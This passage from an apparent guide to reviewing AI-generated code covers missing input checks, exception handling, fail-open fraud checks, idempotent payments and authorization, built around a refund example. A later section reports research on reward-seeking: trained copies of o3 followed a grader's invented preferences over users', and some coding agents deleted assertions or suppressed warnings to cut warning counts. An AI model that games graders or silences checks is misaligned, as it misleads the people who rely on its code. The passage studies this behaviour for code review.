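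Entries can also be too generic. A reviewer could tick off "Validate all input" for the refund amount because `int()` rejects text that is not a number, even if the code accepts invalid amounts. Generic entries also produce false alarms. Vanta's list for the login service required secure cookie settings, and the two older models failed that item every time, although their services set no cookies.

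A list of required checks goes out of date when the business changes its rules. Suppose the shop starts to allow several partial refunds per order. Limiting each refund to the order's price is no longer enough, because a customer could request 100 twice on an order of 100. The entry must now require a limit on the total of all refunds. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026), which covers industrial code, recommends keeping complete links between requirements and the code changes that implement them. These links show a reviewer which entries a change affects. The report also warns that the written requirements may be faulty, and that code may enforce a requirement only in part. For instance, the shop's website might enforce the refund limit while a separate program for the phone app does not.

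Even a good list can narrow a reviewer's attention. *SGCR* (2025), which describes a code review system that uses language models, reports that a model given a list of rules may fixate on it and miss real problems, including some that the rules cover. The system therefore has a model review the code a second time without the list, and other models check what it finds. Human reviewers can also reread the code without the list after they have checked every entry.

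## Finding missing input and boundary checks

After listing the required checks, the reviewer reads the code in three steps to find values the code should reject but processes anyway. The reviewer does this for every function that takes data the program did not produce itself, such as a field in a web request, an uploaded file or a reply from another company's service.

1. Start at the function's first line and note each outside value where it enters.
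2. Ask what the code does if the value is null (absent), empty, out of range, of the wrong type, or acceptable in itself but wrong for the record's current state. Look for a guard condition against each case.
3. Where a guard is missing, follow the value to every line that uses it, until a line rejects it or it does harm.

A guard is effective only if it runs before the first action the program cannot undo. In the refund program, that action is the call to `provider.pay`.

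### The refund amount

The function `refund` takes two values from the customer, the order number and the amount. Existing checks reject most bad order numbers. Flask's `<int:order_id>` accepts only digits, so a request for order "abc" or −5 gets a "not found" reply before the function runs. `get_order_or_404` then rejects numbers that match no order. The order number still needs an ownership check, which is part of authorization.

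The code applies only `int()` to the amount, which converts it and can turn some invalid values into valid ones. A reader can easily mistake `int()` for a check because it raises an exception on text such as "abc". The table shows the results for an order of 100 with no earlier refund.

| Amount requested | What the program does | What it should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Null, or empty text | Ends with error 500 | Reject with a clear message |
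| −40 | Sends −40 to the provider | Reject |
| 0 | Sends 0 and records a refund | Reject |
| `true` | Pays 1 | Reject |
| 100.01 | Pays 100 | Reject |
| 101 | Pays 101 | Reject |
| 60, then 60 again | Pays the first, refuses the second | The same, while the shop allows one refund per order |

The harm from a refund amount of −40 depends on how the payment provider handles it. If the provider refuses the payment with an exception, the request ends there. If it treats a negative payment as a charge, it takes 40 from the buyer. If it ignores the payment without an error, the program still writes a ledger row, so it later answers the buyer's real refund request with "already refunded".

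If the provider accepts an amount of 0, Ben could use it to block Ana's refund without the shop paying out any money.

Testing the upper limit with a request for 100.01 can be misleading. `int()` drops the fraction, so the program refunds 100, and the tester may conclude that it caps refunds at the price. A request for 101 shows that there is no cap. If a developer later replaced `int()` to support cents, the program would pay 100.01 in full.

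Coding agents often fail to reject negative numbers. In December 2025 the security company Tenzai had five agents build applications, including a shop. According to SecurityWeek, four of the five accepted negative orders when the prompt did not say that orders must be positive, and three allowed products with a negative price. In their summary for AppSec Day Israel, a security conference, the researchers said this happens because agents lack "common sense" about how a business works and so depend on explicit instructions. Few people would think to specify that an order must be positive, so reviewers should test for it even when the prompt does not mention it.

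Three lines, placed after the program has loaded the order and replacing the line with `int()`, close all the gaps in the table:

```python
amount = request.json.get("amount")
if type(amount) is not int or not 1 <= amount <= order.amount_paid:
    abort(400)
```

The type test rejects a missing amount, text, fractions and `true`. The more usual `isinstance(amount, int)` would accept `true`, because Python counts it as an integer. The upper bound is what the customer paid, not the list price, because someone who used a voucher may have paid 80 for an order listed at 100. On an unpaid order, `amount_paid` is 0, so no refund passes.

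Some languages let a programmer build a bound into a type. A type `RefundAmount` could reject values below 1, so a payment function that accepted only this type could never receive −40. The reviewer would then check the lower bound in one place, but the upper bound would still have to be checked against the order. *TypePilot* (2025) tested a system that steers models towards such types in Scala. Without it, none of the models wrote code that handled a negative age or a negative input to a Fibonacci function. With it, the code handled most bad inputs. Code from Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters) passed every check, while code from CodeLlama (70 billion) still failed several.

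### Why the upper bound must count earlier refunds

The second refund of 60 fails only because of the "already refunded" guard. If the shop dropped that guard to allow several partial refunds, both requests would pass and the customer would get back 120 on an order of 100, so the bound would have to apply to what is left:

```python
left = order.amount_paid - db.total_refunded(order.id)
if type(amount) is not int or not 1 <= amount <= left:
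    abort(400)
```

`left` is 100 at the first request, so the program pays 60. That leaves 40, so the program rejects a second request for 60 but would still pay 40.

The upper bound now depends on the lower one. Without the lower bound, a recorded refund of −40 would bring the total to −40 and raise `left` to 140. The new code also depends on the lock, because without it two simultaneous requests could both read a total of 0. It depends on the ledger too, because a payment without a ledger row would not count towards the total.

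For any limit in the code, a reviewer can check whether it applies to each request or to the customer's total so far. A cap of 1,000 per bank transfer does little if the customer can make a hundred transfers.

### Following a value to where it does harm

Some dangerous values are present, non-empty and of the right type, so the reviewer discovers the problem only at the line that uses them. For example, many programs fetch a web address that the user supplies, such as to show a preview of a page. An attacker can supply the address of a machine inside the company's network that the server can reach but the attacker cannot. This is called server-side request forgery, and SecurityWeek reports that all five agents in Tenzai's test introduced this vulnerability. The code has to restrict where the server may connect, because an internal address can pass a check that it is well-formed.

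File names also need checking. If a program adds a user's file name to a folder's path, a name containing `../` can point to a file outside the folder. Improta and colleagues scanned 221,795 Java functions from each source, and the scanner flagged this weakness 3,738 times in DeepSeek-Coder's code, 2,886 times in ChatGPT's, 14 times in the human code and 4 times in Qwen2.5-Coder's. In a real project, the calling code might have checked some of the names. Still, the models were given the same tasks, so such large differences suggest that reviewers can't assume that what they expect from one model's code applies to another's.

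Replies from other services need the same checks as customers' input. The refund program treats the fraud service's answer as a yes or no. If a new version of the service's library returned the text "no", Python would count it as true, like any non-empty text, and the refund would go ahead. A null reply would count as false and block the refund. Comparing the answer with `is True` would block the refund in both cases.

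### What the RobGen researchers counted

The most detailed count of missing checks in generated code dates from 2025 and accompanies RobGen, a framework for adding such checks. It is now mostly of historical interest. The four models tested, two sizes each of DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, had between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Each wrote Java code for 230 tasks from CoderEval, a benchmark of realistic programming tasks, and the researchers compared the results with human-written reference code.

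On average, 43.1% of the generated code that compiled was less robust than the reference. The paper's summary gives a lower figure, 35.2% of outputs. The researchers took 437 of the less robust snippets, discarded those too wrong to compare, and read the remaining 400 by hand to see what was missing.

About 90% of the deficiencies were missing conditions of four types. Missing null checks were the most common. The other three were missing checks for a specific value, such as an array length of zero, for a number within a range, and for the value of a Boolean variable that records the program's state. These four types correspond closely to the null, empty, out-of-range and wrong-state cases in the reading procedure. Missing type checks and wrong conditions, such as `<` where the reference had `<=`, were much rarer.

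Missing try-catch blocks, which Java uses to handle exceptions, were also rare. This is weak evidence that the models handled exceptions well, because both the models and the human programmers used these blocks in only about 3% of snippets. Most of the tasks apparently had little need for one.

Around 70% of the deficiencies were on the first line of the function, where the reference code had a guard and the generated code did not. The share ranged from 61.3% for the larger Qwen model to 75.0% for the smaller DeepSeek model. The first line is therefore a good place to start reading, but the rest of the function also needs reading. The researchers recorded only the first deficiency in each snippet, so the count excludes any later ones. In the refund program, the upper bound can't be checked on the first line because the program has to load the order to get the price.

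### The Relative Robustness Index

The researchers used the Relative Robustness Index to decide which code was "less robust". It counts the simplest comparisons in a program's conditions, such as `items == null` or `i < n`. The index is the number of extra comparisons in the generated code minus the number of reference comparisons it lacks, scaled by the number of comparisons involved. A negative index means the generated code is less robust than the reference, and a positive one means it is more robust.

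For example, the reference code might check whether an array is null and whether it is empty. If the generated code checks only for null, it lacks one of the two comparisons and adds none, so the index is (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5.

If the generated code also contains a comparison unrelated to the array, such as whether a page number is greater than 5, the extra comparison offsets the missing one and the index returns to 0. An empty array still causes the same failure.

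The index can therefore miss code that lacks an important check. The researchers read by hand only the snippets with a negative index, so they probably overlooked some missing checks. The index also uses the human code as its standard. If the human-written refund function also lacked an upper bound, the index would not penalize generated code for omitting it. A reviewer measuring a model's code should list the required checks and count how many the code satisfies, rather than count the conditions it contains.

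### Raising the score of "if", and inserting a check afterwards

A language model writes code one token (a word, a symbol or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. In this study the software always picked the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

The researchers examined token scores in 250 snippets at the point where a missing check should have begun. In 63% of cases, "if" was among the top three tokens. With the smaller Qwen model, "if" ranked second in 50.0% of cases and third in 31.7%. The researchers conclude that the models detect the need for a condition but sometimes fail to generate it.

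The ranks don't fully support that conclusion. Many lines of Java begin with "if", so the token may rank high in places where no check is needed. A high rank also doesn't show what condition the model would have written next.

RobGen uses the finding in two ways. First, it raises the score of "if" while the model is writing. When "if" ranks second or third, RobGen adds Δ × (rank − 1) to its score, where Δ is fixed in advance for each of the four models and ranges from 1.63 to 2.29. When "if" ranks fourth or lower, its score doesn't change. For example, when Δ is 2.1, the leading token scores 12.0 and "if" ranks third with 8.5, the new score for "if" is 8.5 + 4.2 = 12.7, so the model starts a condition.

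The other repair comes after the code is complete. If the first line contains no "if", the software inserts the word there and has the model fill in the rest of the condition, given the function's signature before the gap and its body after it. The software keeps only the first complete block and discards conditions that fail simple rules.

Both repairs added many conditions. The human reference code averaged 2.03 comparisons per snippet. The table gives the averages for the generated code, including code from StarCoder2, a fifth model that the researchers added for this test.

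| Model | No repair | Raising "if" | Inserting a check | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 1.37 | 2.87 | 2.32 | 3.32 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 1.45 | 2.99 | 2.42 | 3.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 1.97 | 5.40 | 2.67 | 5.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.76 | 2.93 | 2.48 | 3.22 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.83 | 4.27 | 2.47 | 4.49 |

The index also improved. For the smaller DeepSeek model, raising the probability of "if" cut the share of less robust code from 56.5% to 35.7%. The average reduction across the models is given as 10% in the paper's summary but 20% in its conclusion.

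But any extra condition raises the index, and many of the new ones were probably not the ones needed. With both repairs, the smaller Qwen model wrote nearly three times as many comparisons as before, and well over twice as many as the human programmers. The similarity between its comparisons and theirs rose only from 0.42 to 0.50.

The effect on correctness was mixed. With both repairs, the smaller DeepSeek model's functional pass rate rose from 34.4% to 37.4%. Inserting checks lowered StarCoder2's rate from 41.7% to 39.1%, and raising "if" lowered the smaller Qwen model's from 39.1% to 37.0%. Each change amounts to five to seven of the 230 tasks, so none of them means much. An added condition can break working code, for example by rejecting an empty list that the function should accept.

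Raising the score of the token "if" increased code generation time by less than 5%, while inserting a check increased it by 14% to 79%. People who use a commercial coding agent usually cannot adjust its token scores. They can have a model add missing checks to finished code, or ask for the checks in the prompt, though asking in the prompt helped less than RobGen did in this study.

### Newer models

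Nobody seems to have repeated this count on 2026 models. In the nearest large comparison, Improta and colleagues measured branching as one plus the number of decisions in a function, such as "if" statements and loops. The average in Java was 3.68 for human code and 2.22 for generated code, and they suggest that the models leave out parameter validation, edge cases and error handling.

However, most of that gap comes from differences in length. Generated Java functions were little more than half as long as human ones. Dividing the averages gives about 1.6 decisions per ten lines for generated Java code and 1.9 for human code. In C, the generated code had slightly more decisions per line. The measure also counts every branch, whether or not it rejects bad input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the newest model that wrote code for the full comparison, came closest to the human level of branching in C.

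Two other studies found signs of missing input checks but did not measure how often models omit them. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in code by seven models in four languages, and repeatedly traced failures to weak input handling and missing boundary checks. It left out programs that ran but gave wrong results, so its data would not include a program that ran normally but refunded 101 on an order of 100. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) had three models write 450 scripts for construction safety. GPT-4o-Mini's scripts ran successfully 94.7% of the time, the best rate the study highlights, but it did worst at basic error handling.

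In C and C++, a missing bounds check can also let a program write outside its own data. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) found that C++ programs written by three models triggered runtime memory and arithmetic checks more often than programs written by humans, though formal verification gave the opposite result.

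## Reviewing exception handling

An operation can fail even when its input is valid, for example because the database is down or another company's service doesn't respond. The reviewer finds each call that can fail and reads what the code does if it fails, starting with calls whose effects the program cannot undo. Reading is especially important because tests seldom reach this code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that tests missed as much as 81% of the error-handling code in coding agents' Python changes.

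*OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes the standard that code should handle expected failures at the correct layer and not swallow unexpected exceptions or leak internal errors. The correct layer is the function that has enough information to respond to the failure. A function that reads a file usually can't determine whether its caller can continue without the file, so it should let the exception propagate.

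### No handler, or no look at the result

The effect of a missing handler depends on the surrounding software. Flask catches the exception, replies with error 500 and keeps serving other visitors. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, ends the whole process by default when nothing catches an exception.

```javascript
http.createServer((request, response) => {
  const page = decodeURIComponent(request.url);
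  response.end(render(page));
}).listen(8080);
```

`decodeURIComponent` turns codes such as `%20` back into ordinary characters and raises an exception if a code is malformed. A single request for `/%` therefore stops this server for everyone, and a script can repeat the request after each restart. The weakness is CWE-248, Uncaught Exception.

The reviewer should find out where an exception ends up if no function catches it. Web frameworks usually have an outermost handler, but background workers and scheduled jobs often lack one. To fix this, the developer can wrap each request or job in a handler that logs the exception, reports the failure and moves on to the next request or job. Functions called inside this handler can then let unexpected exceptions propagate. A malformed address is an expected failure, so the code should handle it separately and return a 400 response.

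Some calls report failure through their return value and raise no exception:

```python
vouchers.redeem(code)                # returns False if already used
order.total -= vouchers.value(code)
```

The code ignores the result of `redeem`, so a customer can use one voucher on every order. This is CWE-252, Unchecked Return Value. Adding a `try` block would not help, because `redeem` does not raise an exception. The program has to test the result before it changes the total, for example with `if not vouchers.redeem(code): abort(409)`.

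To find this fault, the reviewer looks for calls whose result the code never uses and checks the documentation for how those calls report failure. The fault is common with database updates, because an update that matches no rows normally returns a count of 0 instead of raising an exception.

### A default in place of an error

A handler that swallows an exception often has to return something, and the value it makes up can defeat a check elsewhere. Suppose the shop allows several partial refunds and uses this function to work out how much is left to refund:

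```python
def total_refunded(order_id):
    try:
        return ledger.sum_refunds(order_id)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Ledger unavailable, using 0")
        return 0
```

On an order of 100 with 60 already refunded, the customer can get back another 40. But if the ledger query fails, the function returns 0, so the program calculates the limit as 100 and allows a refund of that amount. A misspelled column name would cause the same error on every request, but a test with a new order would still pass because nothing has been refunded yet and 0 is correct.

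The closest CWE entry is CWE-390, Detection of Error Condition Without Action. The log message may help someone investigate later, but the calling code never receives it. The correct version of this function has no handler, so the exception propagates and ends the request before any money moves.

Reviewers can search for `except Exception`, a bare `except:` and empty `catch` blocks, then read what each handler returns. A return value is dangerous if it could also be a genuine answer, such as 0 or an empty list. Tools such as *CatchAll* (2026) can generate handlers, but reviewers still have to check what those handlers return.

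Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) describes a journal app that was supposed to summarize each entry, one of more than 15 applications the researchers built with five coding tools. The agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so the call to the summary service failed. The user got the same made-up summary, beginning "Today was a good day", whatever the entry said.

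### A fraud check that fails open

The refund program's fraud check has a handler for timeouts, and the handler approves the refund:

```python
    except TimeoutError:
        return True
```

This is omission 3, an example of CWE-636, Not Failing Securely. Suppose Ben wants a refund of 100 that the fraud service would refuse because of his history. The service can complete 50 checks a second, takes them in order of arrival, and continues with a check even after the shop has stopped waiting. Ben writes a script that requests one-dollar refunds on 200 different orders a second, which the missing ownership check and rate limit allow.

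| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | The script starts. The fraud service receives 200 checks a second and completes 50. |
| 1 second | The service has 150 checks waiting, which is three seconds' work. Ben requests 100 on his own order. |
| 3 seconds | The shop has waited two seconds for an answer. The handler returns `True`, and the provider sends Ben 100. |
| 4 seconds | The fraud service refuses Ben's refund, but the money has gone. |

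Ben may not need the flood, because a refused request leaves no row in the ledger and he can repeat it as often as he likes. If one check in 1,000 takes longer than two seconds anyway, 1,000 attempts give him a 63% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

The smallest repair is to delete the handler. A timeout then ends the request with error 500, and no money moves. A more helpful version tells the customer to try again later:

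```python
def fraud_check_allows(order, amount):
    try:
        answer = fraud_service.allows(order.id, amount, timeout=2)
    except (TimeoutError, ConnectionError):
        log.exception("No fraud check for order %s", order.id)
        abort(503)                   # service unavailable
    return answer is True
```

Returning `False` would also be safe, but the program would tell an honest customer that the shop had refused the refund. Any other exception propagates, which also stops the payment.

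Failing closed prevents Ben from getting his refund approved this way, but his flood of requests can now block everyone else's refunds, so the shop still needs a rate limit. It could also hold refunds for an employee to approve while the service is down.

The same fault can be harder to spot in other programs. If the code sets `allowed = True` before the `try` block and the handler only writes to the log, the check fails open even though no `return True` appears. The reviewer should follow every path through a security check and confirm that the code grants approval only when the check explicitly succeeds.

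### A refund paid twice

Omission 4 is in the two lines that pay the refund and record it:

```python
provider.pay(order.buyer_account, amount)
db.add_ledger_row(order.id, amount)
```

If the second line fails, the operation is left half done. The closest entry is CWE-460, Improper Cleanup on Thrown Exception. Here is how Ana could receive two refunds on an order of 100:

1. Ana requests 100. The ledger has no row for the order, so the "already refunded" guard lets the request through.
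2. The provider sends her 100.
3. The database connection drops, `add_ledger_row` raises an exception, and Ana sees error 500.
4. Ana tries again a minute later. The ledger still has no row, so the guard lets this request through too.
5. The provider sends another 100, and this time the program writes the row.

The shop has paid 200, but its ledger shows 100. Ana may have acted in good faith, because the first reply was an error. The same thing happens if the provider pays and its reply gets lost.

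The obvious repairs don't fully solve the problem. If the program writes the ledger row before it pays, a failure between the two steps means Ana gets no money but sees the message "already refunded". A database transaction, which makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all, can undo the row but cannot reverse the payment. Retrying the ledger write helps during a brief outage, but not if the server stops right after the payment.

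A reliable repair depends on support from the payment provider. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Many providers make payments idempotent by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller sends with the request. The provider stores the result under that key and, if the same key arrives again, returns the stored result without making a second payment.

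The program must save the key before it pays so that it can send the same key again after a failure. The code below replaces everything in `refund` after the checks on the buyer and the amount. The provider's library raises the exception `PaymentRefused` when the provider has definitely rejected a payment.

```python
row = db.get_refund(order.id)
if row and row.status == "paid":
    return {"error": "already refunded"}, 409
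if row is None:
    if not fraud_check_allows(order, amount):
        return {"error": "refused"}, 403
    row = db.add_refund(order.id, amount, key=new_random_key(),
                        status="pending")
    db.commit()                      # saved before any money moves

try:
    provider.pay(order.buyer_account, row.amount, idempotency_key=row.key)
except PaymentRefused:
    db.delete_refund(row)
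    db.commit()
    return {"error": "payment refused"}, 502

db.mark_paid(row)
db.commit()
return {"refunded": row.amount}, 200
```

The program catches only a definite refusal, after which it can safely delete the row and let Ana start again with a new key. After a timeout, the provider may have paid, so the program lets the exception propagate and keeps the pending row for the next attempt.

| What fails | What it leaves behind | What the next request does |
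| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving the pending row | No row, no payment | Starts again |
| The request to the provider, before it arrives | Pending row, no payment | Pays 100 |
| The provider's reply, after it has paid | Pending row, 100 paid | Gets the stored result and marks the row as paid |
| Marking the row as paid | Pending row, 100 paid | Gets the stored result and marks the row as paid |

The first commit also releases the lock on the order, so a second request can start while the first is waiting for the provider. The second request finds the pending row and sends the same key, so the provider still pays only once. If Ana never tries again, a scheduled job should repeat the call for old pending rows. The job has to run before the provider deletes the key, because a deleted key no longer prevents a second payment.

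An idempotency key doesn't prevent duplicate payments if the program creates a new key for every request, because the provider then treats each retry as a new payment. The reviewer should also look for automatic retries, which some libraries perform without a visible loop. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a checklist and scanner for code that conceals its failures, includes a check for retried writes that lack idempotency controls.

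Allowing several partial refunds per order would complicate the design. Two requests for 40 could be two refunds, or one refund and a retry. To tell these apart, the customer's browser would have to create a label when the refund form opens and send it with each attempt. Pending rows would also have to count towards the total refunded.

### Error messages that reveal internals

A handler can stop the operation correctly and still give too much away in its reply:

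```python
except Exception as error:
    return {"error": str(error)}, 500
```

The text of a database error may include the query, the names of tables or another customer's data. If a program returns this text to users, an attacker can send malformed requests and learn from each reply how the program works. This weakness is CWE-209, Generation of Error Message Containing Sensitive Information. A correct handler writes the details to a private log under a random reference number, then sends the user a general message with that number. The reviewer looks for exception text in replies and for debugging modes, which can expose the same details without any handler.

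### Too few handlers or too many

Critics accuse models both of leaving out error handling and of adding too much. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, has published both claims from the same data. It examined 470 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and counted 320 as partly written by AI. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) says that gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI group. A month later, its sponsored article *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* (2026) said that AI pull requests were almost twice as likely to check for errors.

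The second version is probably a mistake. The study counted problems, which fits the first version, and the later article also misdescribes the 470 pull requests as 470 repositories.

Even so, both criticisms can be true of the same program. The refund program's handler for the fraud check does harm, and the program doesn't handle a failed ledger write. The number of handlers is therefore a poor measure of quality.

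The largest 2026 count, in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), is of handlers that catch too much. The study analysed 302,600 commits, or saved changes, marked as coming from one of five AI coding assistants. These commits introduced 41,374 cases of broad exception handling, more than any other problem. It made up 8.5% of all findings and 14.9% of those in Python. In one case, Claude Code added `except: pass` to the archiving program ArchiveBox, which made it ignore any failure to load a metadata file. The project fixed this within hours.

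The count includes some harmless handlers because the rule also flags a broad handler that logs the exception and sends a proper error response. Liu and colleagues had no human-written commits for comparison.

Parris did make that comparison, using 955 files from agents' changes and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. The scanner found 263 cases of exception suppression in the agents' files and 185 in the human-written files. The difference is worth taking seriously, but Parris designed the scanner to look for this pattern and did not match the files by type of application. A web server, for example, needs broad handlers in more places than a mathematics library does.

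The pattern is weaker when agents only restructure existing code. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026) found in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* that broad exception handling was not among the three most common warnings in such changes. This is unsurprising because restructuring should not add new behaviour.

Their study also shows why a fall in warnings may not mean safer code. They examined 100 cases in which agents' changes had removed many warnings. One change added a comment that turned off a warning about a broad handler. Agents also deleted assertions 16 times and replaced them with explicit checks only 4 times. Deleting an assertion silences the warning about it but may remove the only guard. An assertion such as `assert amount <= order.amount_paid` raises an exception when the condition is false, but Python skips all assertions in optimized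 mode, so a guard condition should use `if`.

Counts of security vulnerabilities may include few exception-handling faults, as an older study of Java shows. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) had five models each write solutions to 4,442 tasks, then checked the code with SonarQube, an analyser made by their employer, Sonar. Security vulnerabilities were about 2% of all issues. Inadequate handling of input/output errors, such as a failed file read, made up roughly 5% to 8% of those vulnerabilities, depending on the model. That comes to about 35 findings in more than 22,000 programs.

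Exception handling made up a larger share of the ordinary bugs, at 12% to 17%. This category included broad handlers that did nothing useful and exceptions that the code ignored. An analyser that counts a swallowed exception as a bug can't detect that the exception came from a fraud check. Newer models have replaced all five in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so its percentages don't describe code from current models.

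### Whether training teaches models to hide errors

In a joking post with a serious point, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) complained that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely the exception. He included an absurdly cautious function for dividing one number by another. He blamed reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

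Training on automatic tests gives a model no credit for checks that the tests don't cover. Some programmers argue that it also rewards hiding failures, because a crash lowers the score, while a handler that returns a default value keeps the program running and lets some tests pass that would otherwise fail. They conclude that, over many tasks, training favours silent defaults. Models are indeed trained with automatic scoring, which Karpathy describes as a major new stage in building models in a review of 2025 quoted by Simon Willison (2025).

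The argument is weakest in assuming that returning a default raises the score. If a test expects a total of 60, returning 0 fails just as crashing does. A default helps only when a test doesn't check the affected value, or when a crash would prevent later steps from earning credit. The argument therefore depends on how often training tasks have such weak tests, and developers rarely disclose this. Parris proposes a version of the argument with human raters, who may penalize a visible crash but miss a wrong result.

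*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct experimental evidence on whether a model's coding style follows what it has learned about its grader. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred exception handlers with fallbacks and that users preferred code that stops on an error. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy writes more fallbacks than the second, the model is following the grader over the users.

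They repeated this with two other style choices, quotation marks and ways of building lists, and with other authorities in place of the users. They used four versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over the three choices and 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more, though the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

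Reinforcement learning can make a model's coding style, including its error handling, more sensitive to what a grader seems to prefer. But Højmark and colleagues invented the grader's preferences in their experiment, so it does not show that real graders reward fallbacks.

Parris's file comparison only partly fits the training argument. Agents' files had more swallowed exceptions, but the checks closest to silent defaults showed almost no difference. The scanner found 33 cases of scattered fallbacks in the agents' files and 35 in the human files. For return values that don't distinguish "nothing found" from "failed", the counts were 30 and 32.

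Imitation could explain much of the pattern, since models learn from human code and human programmers swallow exceptions too. Models may also lack the information they need to catch the right exception, which includes what a library can raise and how the calling code will respond. Sabra and colleagues suggest that models fall back on generic exceptions because they see too little of the project.

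Models may also overlook exceptions unless the prompt mentions them. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what short programs would do. When a program raised an exception, GPT-5.2 was right about 15% of the time, which rose to about 81% after the researchers added an instruction and an example about exceptions to the prompt. This could explain missing handlers better than excessive ones, although a model that can't tell which exceptions will occur might also catch them all.

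*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* reports that models given identical prompts also differ in how often they include basic error handling. This suggests that the cause is in how developers built each model, but it could as easily be the training data as the rewards.

Training against crashes is therefore a plausible contributor, but nobody has isolated its effect. Parris calls for a controlled comparison of models before and after training on human feedback. A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with tests that accept silent defaults and the other with tests that require the program to report the failure.

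### When a fallback is right

Some fallbacks are good design. If a shop's recommendation service is down, the product page should appear without recommendations, because customers can still buy the product. The handler should catch only the failures expected from that service and log them, so that someone notices if recommendations stay missing.

How the code uses a default value matters more than where the value comes from. The shop can use yesterday's exchange rate to show an approximate price if the page gives the date, but it should not use that rate to charge a card. The reviewer can follow the default to each place that uses it, as they would an outside value. If the default affects a payment, a permission or a stored record, the code should stop and report the failure.

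## Checking authorization and other application-wide controls

A program can reject every bad value, handle every exception correctly and still let someone do something they aren't authorized to do. If Ben requests a one-dollar refund on Ana's order, the amount is valid, the order exists and no call fails, so the refund goes through unless the program checks whether Ben is allowed to request it. A reviewer finds such gaps by working out who is allowed to perform each action, then trying it as someone who isn't.

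1. List every entry point, which is any way for someone to start one of the program's operations.
2. Make a table of actions against callers, and write the expected answer in each cell.
3. For each cell, find the line of code that enforces the answer.
4. Send each request as each caller, and compare the replies with the table.

The expected answers, like the rest of the required checks, come from the shop's rules. The reviewer then makes a second pass to look for application-wide controls such as rate limits.

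### Finding every entry point

Most web frameworks can list the addresses they serve, as Flask does with `flask routes`. The list includes pages that nothing links to, whose addresses an attacker may guess, but it can omit other ways into the application.

One of these is the WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that the browser and server can message each other at any time. Code that checks logins on ordinary requests may not run when a browser opens a WebSocket. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, published in March 2026, describes a test by DryRun Security, which sells an AI code reviewer. The company had three coding agents each build a racing game and a web application for tracking children's allergies. All three wrote a correct login check for the game's ordinary requests, but none attached it to the WebSocket.

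Some frameworks also expose functions that have no obvious URL. In Next.js, a Server Action is a function that runs on the server when a user submits a form or presses a button. Anyone can call it by writing their own request, even if the button appears only on a page for staff, so the function itself has to check that the caller is authorized. The reviewer should also look for debugging pages, storage that serves uploaded files, and databases that accept queries directly from the browser.

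### Three refund requests and four callers

Suppose the shop now lets customers look up a refund, and holds refunds for an employee to approve when the fraud service is down. It adds two functions to the refund program:

```python
@app.get("/orders/<int:order_id>/refund")
@login_required
def show_refund(order_id):
    order = db.get_order_or_404(order_id)
    if order.buyer_id != current_user.id and not current_user.is_support:
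        abort(403)
    return db.refund_details(order.id), 200

@app.post("/orders/<int:order_id>/refund/approve")
@login_required
def approve_refund(order_id):
    if not current_user.is_support:
        abort(403)
    order = db.get_order_or_404(order_id, lock=True)
    pay_held_refund(order)
    return {"approved": order.id}, 200
```

The table gives the expected responses for an order that belongs to Ana. Code 401 means the visitor has not logged in, and 403 means the logged-in user isn't allowed to make the request.

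| Request | Anonymous visitor | Ana, the owner | Ben, another customer | Support staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request a refund | 401 | 200 | 403 | 403 |
| View the refund | 401 | 200 | 403 | 200 |
| Approve a held refund | 401 | 403 | 403 | 200 |

Support staff get a 403 in the first row because only the buyer may request a refund. This also prevents one employee from both requesting and approving a refund on a customer's order. An employee who shops with a staff account could still do both on their own order. The reviewer should ask the shop whether it allows that, and add a column for support staff who own the order.

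The next step is to find the line behind each cell. `@login_required` enforces the whole anonymous column, and the two new functions each have a line that returns 403 to the wrong users. The original function `refund` has no such line. Ben gets a 200 where the table has a 403, which is omission 1, and support staff get a 200 for the same reason. One check, placed just after the program loads the order, corrects both cells:

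```python
if order.buyer_id != current_user.id:
    abort(403)
```

The last step is to send the requests. This test covers the first row and runs once for each caller:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("caller, expected", [
    ("anonymous", 401), ("owner", 200),
    ("other_customer", 403), ("support", 403),
])
def test_who_may_request_refund(caller, expected, browsers,
                                new_order, payments):
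    reply = browsers[caller].post(f"/orders/{new_order.id}/refund",
                                  json={"amount": 40})
    assert reply.status_code == expected
    assert len(payments) == (1 if expected == 200 else 0)
```

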